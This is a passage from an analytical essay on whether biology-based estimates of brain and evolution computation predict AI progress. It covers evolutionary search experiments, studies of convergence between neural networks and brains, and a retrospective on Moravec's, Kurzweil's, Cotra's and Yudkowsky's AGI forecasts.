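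Moravec was describing programs that people wrote by hand. A programmer can write down the rules of algebra, but not how she recognises a cup. Once engineers began to train networks on examples, the order in which machines gained skills changed. By 2015, the best image classifiers made fewer mistakes than a human tester on a standard set of photographs. In 2020, GPT-3 could write fluent prose but got only about 29% of two-digit multiplications right. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

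So trained networks learned to see first, then to write, and then to do hard mathematics, which is roughly evolution's order. Movement didn't fit the pattern. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing. Only six finished, and the fastest took 2 hours 40 minutes, more than twice the winning man's time. That month, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, although it often made mistakes.

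The supply of examples explains why robots lag behind language models at least as well as evolutionary age does. The internet contains vast amounts of text and many pictures, but hardly any records of the forces and joint angles involved in washing dishes. Language models could learn mathematics partly because people had written so much of it down. If this explanation is right, robots should improve as companies collect more data from them, even at abilities as old as walking.

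Moravec's list was also selective. Across a wider list, an ability's age is a poor guide to how soon engineers will reproduce it. Keeping a body at a steady temperature is an old ability, and a cheap thermostat can do something similar for a house. Understanding a joke is a recent ability, and programmers struggled with it for decades. The paradox looks like a law if we choose only chess and algebra from the recent abilities and only seeing and walking from the old ones.

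### Evolution run on a computer

Natural selection and engineering differ in both method and setting. Some researchers run mutation and selection on computers, which keeps evolution's method but changes the setting, so their results can help us tell which difference matters more.

In neuroevolution, a program starts with networks whose connections have random strengths. It makes slightly altered copies, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist who works on neuroevolution, says in Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* that one of the method's biggest drawbacks is how much computation it takes. Random changes often make a network worse before it gets better, whereas ordinary training improves it gradually.

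Kenneth Stanley and his student Joel Lehman found that what such a program selects for can also matter a great deal. They evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. In one version, the program kept the robots that ended up closest to the exit, measured in a straight line, and produced a successful robot in only 3 of 40 runs. In the other version, it ignored the exit and kept the robots whose behaviour was most unlike that of the others, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Robots selected for closeness got stuck in dead ends next to the exit, while those selected for novelty tried other routes and reached it by accident.

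Shulman and Bostrom suggested that engineers could use much less computation than evolution did by selecting only for intelligence, which natural selection never did. But the maze experiment shows that selecting directly for a goal can make a search fail. Stanley points out that our ancestors included flatworms, which had two matching sides but were not clever, and nobody selecting for intelligence would have known to keep the matching sides. Selecting only for intelligence probably does save computation on some tasks, but we can't assume that everything else evolution selected for was waste.

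Engineers can also write a program that returns to an earlier point in its search and explores from there, whereas natural selection can't go back to a promising animal from a million years ago. In 2019 Stanley and four colleagues at Uber AI Labs used this method to beat the human record at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to find keys in a maze of rooms. Their program, which used no neural network, acted at random, saved every new position it reached, and later returned to saved positions to explore further.

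### Programs that rediscover learning methods

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and three colleagues at Google published in 2020, used evolution to search for learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, for setting up its memory, making predictions and learning from the right answers. All three parts began empty. The search scored each program on how well it learned to tell apart two kinds of small picture. It repeatedly took a few programs at random, copied the best one with a random change, such as an added or deleted instruction, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

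The search found simple linear models, and then two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. The best programs went on to use several other techniques, including averaging a network's parameters over time and rescaling the gradient to a standard size. The search is therefore an exception to Byrnes's claim that people write the learning algorithms, but a modest one, because researchers had already invented these techniques.

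The designers tried not to build in the solution, so they left out any operation that came from machine learning and used mostly school mathematics. But their other choices helped the search. They supplied operations on whole vectors and matrices, which neural networks are built from. They also divided each program into a part that predicts and a part that learns, and gave the learning part the right answer after every prediction. Even so, good programs were extremely rare, and for one simple task only about one program in 10^12 was acceptable.

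AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves programs using a language model instead of random mutation. The model reads some of the best programs so far and suggests changes, and an automatic test scores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method since 1969 had needed 49. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

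AlphaEvolve's matches are weak evidence that separate searches find the same solutions. Its language model was trained on a large amount of human mathematics and computer science, which may have included the answers or the tricks that lead to them. AutoML-Zero's rediscoveries are more informative because its mutations were random, though its results were much less useful.

In October 2025, *Nature* published a reinforcement-learning rule that another DeepMind program had discovered. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for success. Many agents played 57 Atari games, and a separate network determined how each agent changed after playing. The program then adjusted that network so that the agents earned more reward. The rule did better on these games than any rule people had designed, and it also worked well on games not used in the search. Because the program used gradients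 rather than mutations, it resembled natural selection only in that it searched automatically for a way of learning.

The researchers let the agents make some predictions without specifying what to predict. The finished rule used an agent's later predictions to correct its earlier ones, which is the central idea of temporal-difference learning, a method people had been using for decades. The discovery was not completely independent, because the researchers had also given every agent a conventional prediction of future reward, defined by hand.

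These rediscoveries support Cannell's view that different paths can lead to related endpoints. People found backpropagation by doing calculus, and AutoML-Zero found it by making random changes to code. However, both worked with numbers, matrices and exact arithmetic on a digital computer. Natural selection also used mutation, but it worked with cells and probably didn't arrive at backpropagation in its usual form. In this case, the result seems to have depended more on the materials than on the search method.

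One example can't settle the matter, and researchers are more likely to notice and report a technique in evolved code if they already have a name for it. Still, the example suggests that Yudkowsky and Shimi put too much weight on the difference between blind search and human insight. Engineers build AI from different parts than a brain's, which may be a stronger reason to doubt that it will resemble one.

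## Whether artificial networks come to resemble brains

When engineers train a network to recognise photographs, they choose its layout, but gradient descent sets its millions of parameters from a random starting point. The training uses no information about how brains recognise things. If the trained network still processes images much as a monkey's brain does, this may be because there are few good ways to do it, so almost any successful search ends at one of them.

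If there are few good solutions, artificial networks could come to resemble even the parts of the brain that nobody understands yet. This would support Cannell's argument more than his claim that engineers copy the brain does. It would also weaken Shimi's objection that evolution and research follow different paths.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that convergence is more likely when the task is hard. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer could sort ordinary photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

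They define one task as harder than another if everything that solves it also solves the other. The harder task then can't have more solutions, and they admit that this makes the principle a tautology. But the solutions in a smaller set aren't always more alike. For example, the multiples of 100 are all multiples of 10, yet they are further apart. We need experiments to find out whether the solutions to hard tasks are more alike.

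In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues tested this on 3,400 small networks with feedback connections, which allow a network to remember. One of the four tasks was to remember the last signal on each of several channels. Going from 3 channels to 32 raised the number of possible combinations of signals from 8 to about four billion. For each version of the task, they trained 50 networks from different random starting points until all had reached a similar accuracy, then compared them.

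Huang and colleagues found that the way the networks' activity changed over time became more alike as the task got harder, which is what the principle predicts. This was true on all four tasks. The networks' connection strengths, however, became less alike. Difficulty also did not have the same effect when the researchers compared patterns of activity without regard to how they changed over time.

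Larger networks were more alike in their activity, connections and behaviour. Cao and Yamins had suggested using networks only just large enough for the task, reasoning that these have fewer ways to differ.

Other experiments show that networks can solve the same task in different ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions from networks with identical settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that produce several rhythms.

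*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that were trained one after another, with each new one penalised if its activity was too similar to that of its predecessors. The new networks still solved standard neuroscience tasks, but they stored memories in activity that kept changing, whereas the usual solution stores them in a steady state. Some also did better than the usual networks in difficult conditions that were absent from training. The usual networks therefore resembled one another partly because ordinary training favours a certain kind of solution, and natural selection may not favour the same kind.

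### From a principle to a theorem

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. In the simplest case, each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z), so it outputs zero unless z is positive.

Suppose we can calculate one network's activity from another's at two neighbouring layers, using only weighted sums and constants. When a unit switches on, it puts a kink in the signal to the next layer. A weighted sum can't smooth out that kink, so the other network must have a unit that switches on for the same inputs. If a layer has d units and no network could do the task with fewer than m of them in use, at least a fraction m/d of the units must match one to one. For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs 600, at least 60% must match.

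Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks are related by weighted sums in their last layer, then under further conditions their units match in the earlier layers too. They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

"Minimal" means roughly that no layer has redundant units. They say researchers still need to check whether real networks and brains meet this condition, and whether learning avoids the rare exceptions to the theorem. The theorem also assumes that both systems are made of the same simple kind of unit and already agree at the last layer. Two networks trained on the same labels may well agree there, but a network and a monkey may not. So the theorem could explain why a rough resemblance would become a detailed one, but we need measurements to know whether the rough resemblance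 exists.

### Edge detectors

Many cells in V1, the first visual area of the brain's cortex, respond to edges at a particular angle and place. Image networks usually develop similar detectors in their first layer. The best-known example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Its layout came partly from biology, but its detectors started as random numbers.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already shown in 1996 that edge detectors can develop without labels or that layout. They had a program describe small patches of nature photographs using as few active units as possible, and its units became edge detectors. Edges are so common in natural scenes that they can be used to describe almost any picture compactly.

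Later layers are less alike across networks than early ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers used a simple adapter to join the first part of one image network to the last part of another. The joined network worked better when the join came early. This makes sense if the images largely determine what the early layers do, while the later layers depend more on the task.

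Recent work has not overturned the finding about edges, and Yamins and Nayebi still treat it as one of the main facts a theory should explain. It is the clearest case of convergence, but detecting edges is also one of the simplest things a visual system does.

### Predicting the activity of neurons

To compare deeper layers with the brain, researchers show a monkey a large set of pictures and record how strongly each neuron responds. They show the network the same pictures. For each neuron, they find a weighted sum of the units in one layer that reproduces the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then use those weights to predict its responses to the rest.

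A neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, and no model can predict this random variation. Researchers estimate it by showing the same pictures repeatedly, and treat the remaining variation as the ceiling on what a model can explain. If 40% of the variation in a neuron's responses is random, the ceiling is 60%, and a model that explains 30% of the variation reaches half the ceiling.

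In 2014 Yamins and colleagues selected a network for its ability to recognise objects, not for matching neurons. It predicted about half of the explainable variation in neurons' responses in inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area that helps monkeys recognise objects. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict these responses better.

Yamins and Nayebi write that researchers have since found similar matches for hearing, touch, movement and language. They add that early layers usually match early brain areas best, and late layers match late ones. This is evidence that the matches don't come only from a flexible fitting method, because a method that could fit anything would match every layer to every area equally well.

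But the best image networks no longer seem to become more like brains as they become more accurate. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports three experiments in which networks became worse at predicting inferotemporal neurons as their accuracy on photographs rose. The more accurate networks relied on different parts of the picture than the neurons did. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) found that the match with primates had levelled off on three tests and in some cases was getting worse. The title of a 2026 paper, *Only Brains Align with Brains*, makes a broader claim.

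If there were only one good way to recognise objects, networks should get closer to it as they improve. Cao and Yamins could reply that monkeys did not evolve to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and that different tasks have different solutions. That reply is reasonable, but a defender could use it to explain away almost any mismatch between networks and brains. To make the principle testable, researchers need to say in advance which task should produce a brain-like network.

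The results for language have a different weakness. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some recordings of brain activity from people reading sentences. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the three datasets behind this result. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, whatever the person is reading. If researchers choose at random which moments to use for fitting and which for testing, a model can score well by exploiting this resemblance. A simple feature that encoded only closeness in time did better than the language models.

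### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of the points in a triangular grid across the floor. They seem to help animals keep track of where they are. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns in networks trained to track position. This looked like strong evidence for convergence, because the pattern is unusual and nobody had built it into the networks directly.

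In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete examined more than 11,000 networks trained on this kind of task. Nearly 90% learned to track their position, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells. Whether they did depended on the training setup, especially on how the network had to output its position. Grid-like cells appeared when the output took the form of simulated cells with a particular response pattern, which the researchers considered biologically unrealistic.

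Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked on the earlier models, replied that their theory already predicted which settings would produce grids and which would not. This defends the theory, but it also confirms that the task of tracking position does not force a network to have grids. In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others got grids of several sizes, as real animals have, by training networks to have certain properties of a good code for space. So networks can develop grids for a principled reason, although researchers first have to choose the right objective. The title of a 2026 review puts the remaining problem as a question: *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*

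### Different inputs that look the same to a network

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. Such pairs are metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Metamers show which differences a system ignores. If a network and a person ignored the same differences, two pictures that the network processed as equivalent would look alike to the person.

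In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied networks that process images or sounds. To make each "metamer", they adjusted an artificial picture or sound until a chosen layer of the network responded to it in the same way as to a natural one. When they used a late layer, people often could not recognise the metamer. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difference between the networks and people.

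Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, especially the ones that people found difficult. Each network therefore ignored some things that the task did not require it to. A network's score for predicting brain activity was also a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers. This is a serious problem for the scores, since two systems can respond similarly to ordinary pictures and still disagree completely about unusual ones.

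Feather and others have since proposed a stricter standard, which Yamins and Nayebi describe. A model would pass only if its behaviour and internal activity differed from an animal's by no more than one animal's differ from another's.

### A shared representation of the world

Huh and colleagues make a more ambitious claim than Cao and Yamins. They think that networks with different designs, trained on different tasks and kinds of data, are converging on one representation, which reflects the world that produced the data. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

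"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 image networks and finds that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. It also compares image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, one list contained the other pictures that the image network treated as most similar, and a second contained those whose captions the language model treated as most similar. The two lists overlapped more when the language model was better.

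The overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With lists of ten, the two models' lists shared about 1.6 neighbours on average. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, chance alone would produce an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the observed overlap was about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining differences are noise or real disagreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. An experiment that penalised networks for similarity gives reason for caution about the third cause, because it found that less usual solutions can also work well.

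*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies a problem with some of the evidence. Many similarity measures give higher scores to networks with more units per layer, even if the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

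To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between the language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

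This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over all layers can remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they cover near neighbours or the whole pattern. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that representations are converging, but says researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to. The agreement about near neighbours has held up best.

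The claim that brains have the same representation goes further. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if it is true, then larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle both pictures and text should all match brains better. The results for inferotemporal cortex fit this prediction badly, since image networks have been matching the brain less closely as they become more capable.

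### Four explanations of a resemblance

A network may resemble a brain because the task requires it, because its training data come from people, because engineers borrowed its architecture from brains, or because the measure of resemblance is too lenient. Only the first would give us reason to expect engineers who ignored brains to build something similar.

In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues trained image networks without human labels and found that the best of them predicted the responses of monkeys' visual neurons about as well as networks trained with labels. Networks trained on video from cameras worn on young children's heads also predicted the responses well. So the resemblance in vision doesn't depend on people having sorted the pictures into categories.

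We can't do the same for language, because people wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from. A model may resemble a human brain simply because human brains produced its data. Even a perfect match would therefore be weak evidence that a different kind of intelligence would process language the same way.

Researchers can estimate how much the architecture contributes by testing a network before it has learned anything. Yamins and Nayebi report that untrained networks often predict neural activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. The architecture, some of which engineers took from biology, therefore accounts for some of the predictive accuracy. The improvement with training is evidence that learning the task also matters. Huh and colleagues mention a less direct way that designs borrow from biology, which is that researchers often want AI to think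 like people and may drop designs that don't, even if those designs could have worked.

Researchers can use shuffled data and metamers to test whether a measure is too lenient. They can also check whether different measures agree. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of three common measures across many models, with pairwise correlations of 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73. At those levels, the choice of measure can easily change which network looks most like a brain.

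The best test of whether a task forces networks to resemble brains is to change the task and keep everything else the same. Huang and colleagues did this for networks, but not for brains. Another test is whether networks can do the task without the resemblance. Most of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied did their task without grid cells. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* reports that networks matched the brain better after extra training to rely on the parts of a picture that people use. If learning to recognise objects were enough to force the match, the networks wouldn't have needed this extra training.

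Together, the experiments support the idea that artificial networks and brains both develop edge detectors and process visual information in roughly the same order. They give much weaker support for similarity in the details of later layers or in how the two represent space.

### What a resemblance leaves open

Two networks can have the same representation but need very different amounts of computation. Suppose we replace every unit in two neighbouring layers with ten identical copies, and connect all the copies. A comparison based on weighted sums would give the same result, because the copies carry no new information. But the layers would have a hundred times as many connections between them, and so need about a hundred times as many operations. We therefore can't infer from a high similarity score whether an AGI will need as many operations per second as a brain.

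Convergence tells us even less about how much computation the search requires. After less than a week of training on two graphics cards, AlexNet had developed edge detectors like those that animals have after hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Its designers drew on earlier research, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that two searches can find similar solutions using vastly different amounts of computation. Convergence therefore doesn't support the evolution anchor.

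The match between a network's layers and the brain's visual areas concerns the order in which a finished system processes a picture, which takes a brain a fraction of a second. It doesn't show that engineers will develop abilities in the order that evolution did. A network could detect edges before objects in every photograph, and engineers could still build machines that write essays before machines that walk well.

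## How forecasts based on biology have turned out

One pair of figures is too few to calculate a correlation, but people have been forecasting AI from estimates of the computation done by the brain or by evolution since the 1980s. If these quantities are a good guide to what engineers need, forecast dates based on them should be more accurate than dates that ignore biology.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

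In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec expects strong AI around 2010, based on an estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He says computers are improving so fast that an error of a factor of a thousand in this estimate would shift the date by only ten years.

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to the real Moravec. One quoted a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Another found the phrase "human equivalence in 40 years" in *Mind Children*, which would mean about 2028. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), like Yudkowsky, gives Moravec's 1988 forecast as 2010, and adds that in 1999 he changed it to 2040.

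Moravec's AI forecast was wrong if he meant 2010, but may still prove right if he meant 2028. Either way, his hardware forecasts were good, or even too cautious. By 2017, a $700 graphics card could do 10^13 operations per second, but that hardware alone did not provide human-level AI.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and in 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. A high-end graphics card in 2023 sold for about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10^13 operations per second. So he was too optimistic by a factor of a few hundred, or somewhat less if we count the low-precision operations that AI programs mostly use. He forecast AGI for the late 2020s.

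On the 2028 reading, Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates for the brain differed by a factor of 2,000, but they predicted nearly the same date because Kurzweil expected the price of computing to fall much faster. If both turn out to be right about the date, at least one of them will have reached it from wrong estimates.

### How Cotra reached 2052

Cotra's 2020 report uses several biological anchors rather than one figure for the brain. Three of them, which fall between her lifetime and evolution anchors, estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They differ in the network's "horizon", which is the time between an action and feedback on whether it worked. Astral Codex Ten compares a slot-machine player, who finds out in a second, with a company founder, who might wait ten years. Longer horizons increase the computation needed for training.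 Another anchor treats the human genome as if it were a network with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% is for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with the methods of 2020.

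Cotra then worked out when somebody could afford each amount of computation, assuming that the 2020 price of $1 for 10^17 operations halved every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of a country's GDP. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

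### Platt's law

The writer Charles Platt joked that people always forecast strong AI for thirty years after the date of the forecast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, mentioned this rule in a 1993 speech. In the abstract, he predicted that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Yudkowsky noticed that Cotra's median, which he gives as 2050, was also exactly thirty years away. If forecasters choose thirty years because it sounds reasonable, we can't learn anything about AI from their dates.

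AI Impacts had collected enough dated forecasts to test the law. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue thought the data supported it fairly well for a half-joking law, and another saw a median of about 35 years in the forecasts made since 1994. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply then fitted a straight line to the data. If the law were exact, the line would stay thirty years ahead of the date of the forecast. The fitted line matched the law badly and implied that a forecast made in 2020 would predict a date more than thirty years away.

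Extreme values strongly affect this kind of regression, so the commenter reran it without forecasts for dates after 2100, and admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary. The new line was closer to Platt's, and the median forecast was 25 years out. But removing the most distant dates was bound to bring the results closer to thirty years, so this is weak support for the law, and the data show a loose tendency to forecast dates a few decades away.

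Karnofsky replied that "a few decades away" may have been a good forecast for the last few decades. If AGI arrives in 2030, people who said in 2000 that it was thirty years away will have been right. Vinge gave a more careful forecast later in his speech, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

A better test of Cotra's method is to compare the dates it gives when run in different years. If it followed Platt's law and always gave a date 30 years away, it would have given 2030 in the year 2000 and would give 2056 now. Yudkowsky's imagined Open Philanthropy says that the method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. With newer data it points to about 2030, which is four years away.

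### The 2026 review

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander asks why Cotra's forecast now looks about twenty years too late even though so many of her assumptions have held up. He reports that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, whereas she expected 3.6.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines AGI as AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI, which found that the physical computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and that algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two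 gives combined growth of about 10.7 times a year.

The 3.6 is Epoch's figure for physical computation, which Alexander may have mistaken for what Cotra and Davidson expected. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that each year spending would grow 1.41 times, a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much computation, and algorithms would improve 1.3 times, for combined growth of about 2.4 times a year. Another revision of Davidson's model gives his original assumption as about 2.5. If these figures are right, the forecasters' error was larger than the review says.

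Crox got the corrected date of 2030 by putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model rather than Cotra's. But a simplified version of Cotra's calculation, shown in the table, gives a similar answer. It keeps her assumptions about prices and spending, treats each anchor as an exact number, and changes only the rate at which algorithms improve.

| Operations needed with 2020 methods | Date if algorithms improve 30% a year | Date if they improve threefold a year |
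|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2032 | 2026 |
| 10^33 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 10^36 | 2051 | 2034 |
| 10^41 | 2071 | 2041 |

(The last row assumes that algorithms can improve without limit. Cotra thought they could reduce the evolution anchor by only about five orders of magnitude, which would put both dates near 2078.)

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten years, so Alexander is right that this one input caused most of the error. Cotra's other inputs were impressively accurate. A billion dollars at her predicted price for 2025 would have bought 4 × 10^26 operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to take more than 10^26 operations to train. But Cotra made this prediction by extending trends in spending and chip prices, without using biology.

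### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Besides the study of image recognition, she knew of an older survey of six fields. According to a colleague's summary of that survey, the computation needed halved every 13 to 36 months.

She had two reasons for expecting slower progress towards transformative AI. First, researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but they can't measure progress towards a system that doesn't exist yet. Second, such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons pushed her estimate in the wrong direction, although both sound sensible. Her adjustment was not the main problem, because using the rate from the image-recognition study, a halving every 16 months (about a 1.7-fold improvement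 each year), brings the medium-horizon date in the simplified calculation forward only from 2040 to 2036.

A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected that the study made no difference, because Cotra might have changed some other input to keep a respectable date if she had known that algorithms were improving faster. Alexander answered that she had only one usable study, so she could not have chosen a very different number, and that her other inputs were mostly right. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none of them was simply a faster rate for algorithms. That shows she could have reached an earlier date in 2020, but it isn't evidence that social pressure stopped her.

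Newer estimates of how fast algorithms improve still differ widely. Epoch estimates a threefold improvement each year, but one analyst's median estimate for OpenAI since January 2023 is tenfold. If algorithms had improved tenfold every year since 2020, the simplified calculation would put the medium-horizon date in 2026. The estimates differ partly because people measure different tasks and model sizes. The corrected date of 2030 therefore depends on a rate that researchers still disagree about.

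### Did the anchors matter?

Alexander says the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the result. He can't tell whether the model worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

The anchors also matter less when progress is fast. If algorithms improve threefold a year, raising the requirement a millionfold, from 10^30 operations to 10^36, delays AGI by only eight years. Someone who ignored biology and picked any number in that range would have got a similar date. AGI arriving in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that the amount of computation AI needs is correlated with the amount the brain needs.

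The medium-horizon anchor is only partly based on biology. Cotra starts with an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and multiplies it by ten to allow for worse engineering. Most of the remaining seventeen orders of magnitude come from measurements of how much training neural networks need and from her guess about the horizon.

Alexander tries to check Cotra's horizons against tests by METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. He argues that systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so the short-horizon anchor must be too low, and that AGI probably won't need to handle tasks lasting years. But Cotra's horizon is the time before a network gets feedback during training, while METR's is the length of the tasks the finished system can complete. A model could learn from feedback on single words and still complete a task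 that takes a person all day.

Alexander says the 2030 date "matches the current vibes". But matching other forecasts is a weak test, because many of them extend the same trends in computation. As of October 2026, people don't agree that AGI has arrived, so nobody can yet check any of these dates against the actual event.

Cotra's original forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. If it arrives by then, she won't have been refuted, but someone who said 30% will have given three times as much probability to what happened. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, thought her range was too narrow because she used single values for the rates at which prices and algorithms improve. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the whole model depended on a few rough guesses, including the forecast for algorithms. He was more worried about Moore's law, which hasn't mattered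 much so far, but his general complaint was a good one.

### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky also made a forecast that failed. In 1999, aged nineteen, he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off. By 2021 he was refusing to name a median year, though he admitted acting as if it were well before 2050.

In his clearest prediction, he mostly suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact architecture with existing training methods would level off near what he would expect of a GPT-4. OpenAI released the actual GPT-4 in March 2023. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimates that GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR (May 2026) estimates at least 16 hours, though it considers its tests unreliable for tasks longer than that.

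Progress has clearly not stopped near GPT-4, but developers didn't get there by scaling the exact GPT architecture. Three of the changes are especially important:

- **Mixture-of-experts** divides a network into many smaller parts and uses only a few of them for each word. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time.
- **Reinforcement learning** now follows text prediction, with rewards for results such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.
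- **Reasoning at run time**, in long written chains of steps, lets a model use more computation on harder questions.

Yudkowsky expected the prediction error to stop falling, and on the evidence so far he was probably wrong. Alexander reports that the regular relationship between computation and error has mostly held. Yudkowsky can still say that nobody has tested his claim exactly as he put it.

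He also didn't expect mixture-of-experts to succeed, and many leading models now use it. He added that he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising. But he was right about the broader point he used it to illustrate, that even a modest improvement within deep learning could ruin Cotra's calculation if it saved computation faster than she assumed.

Whether today's methods count as a new paradigm is partly a matter of definition. Models still consist mostly of transformers, and developers still train them by gradient descent. Alexander sees a jump in METR's results around 2024, when developers began to use reasoning at run time, but he doesn't think it was the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Someone in 2020 would recognise most parts of a 2026 model, but might be surprised by how much of its ability comes from training after the text-prediction stage and from computation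 used while answering.

Yudkowsky predicted that if AGI came around 2025, developers might use methods that some researchers already knew, and that if it came around 2040, they would use methods Cotra couldn't foresee. In both cases, AGI would arrive before her median. Alexander gives him credit for this, and the direction looks right. But the prediction was fairly safe, since it allowed for both old and new methods. It would be wrong if AGI took until the 2050s, or if it arrived around 2040 through the methods of 2020.

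His prediction about future forecasters looks less accurate so far. He said that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another estimate from biology putting AGI thirty years away. This could still happen, but the best-known method of that kind now gives a date only a few years away.

### The computation used so far

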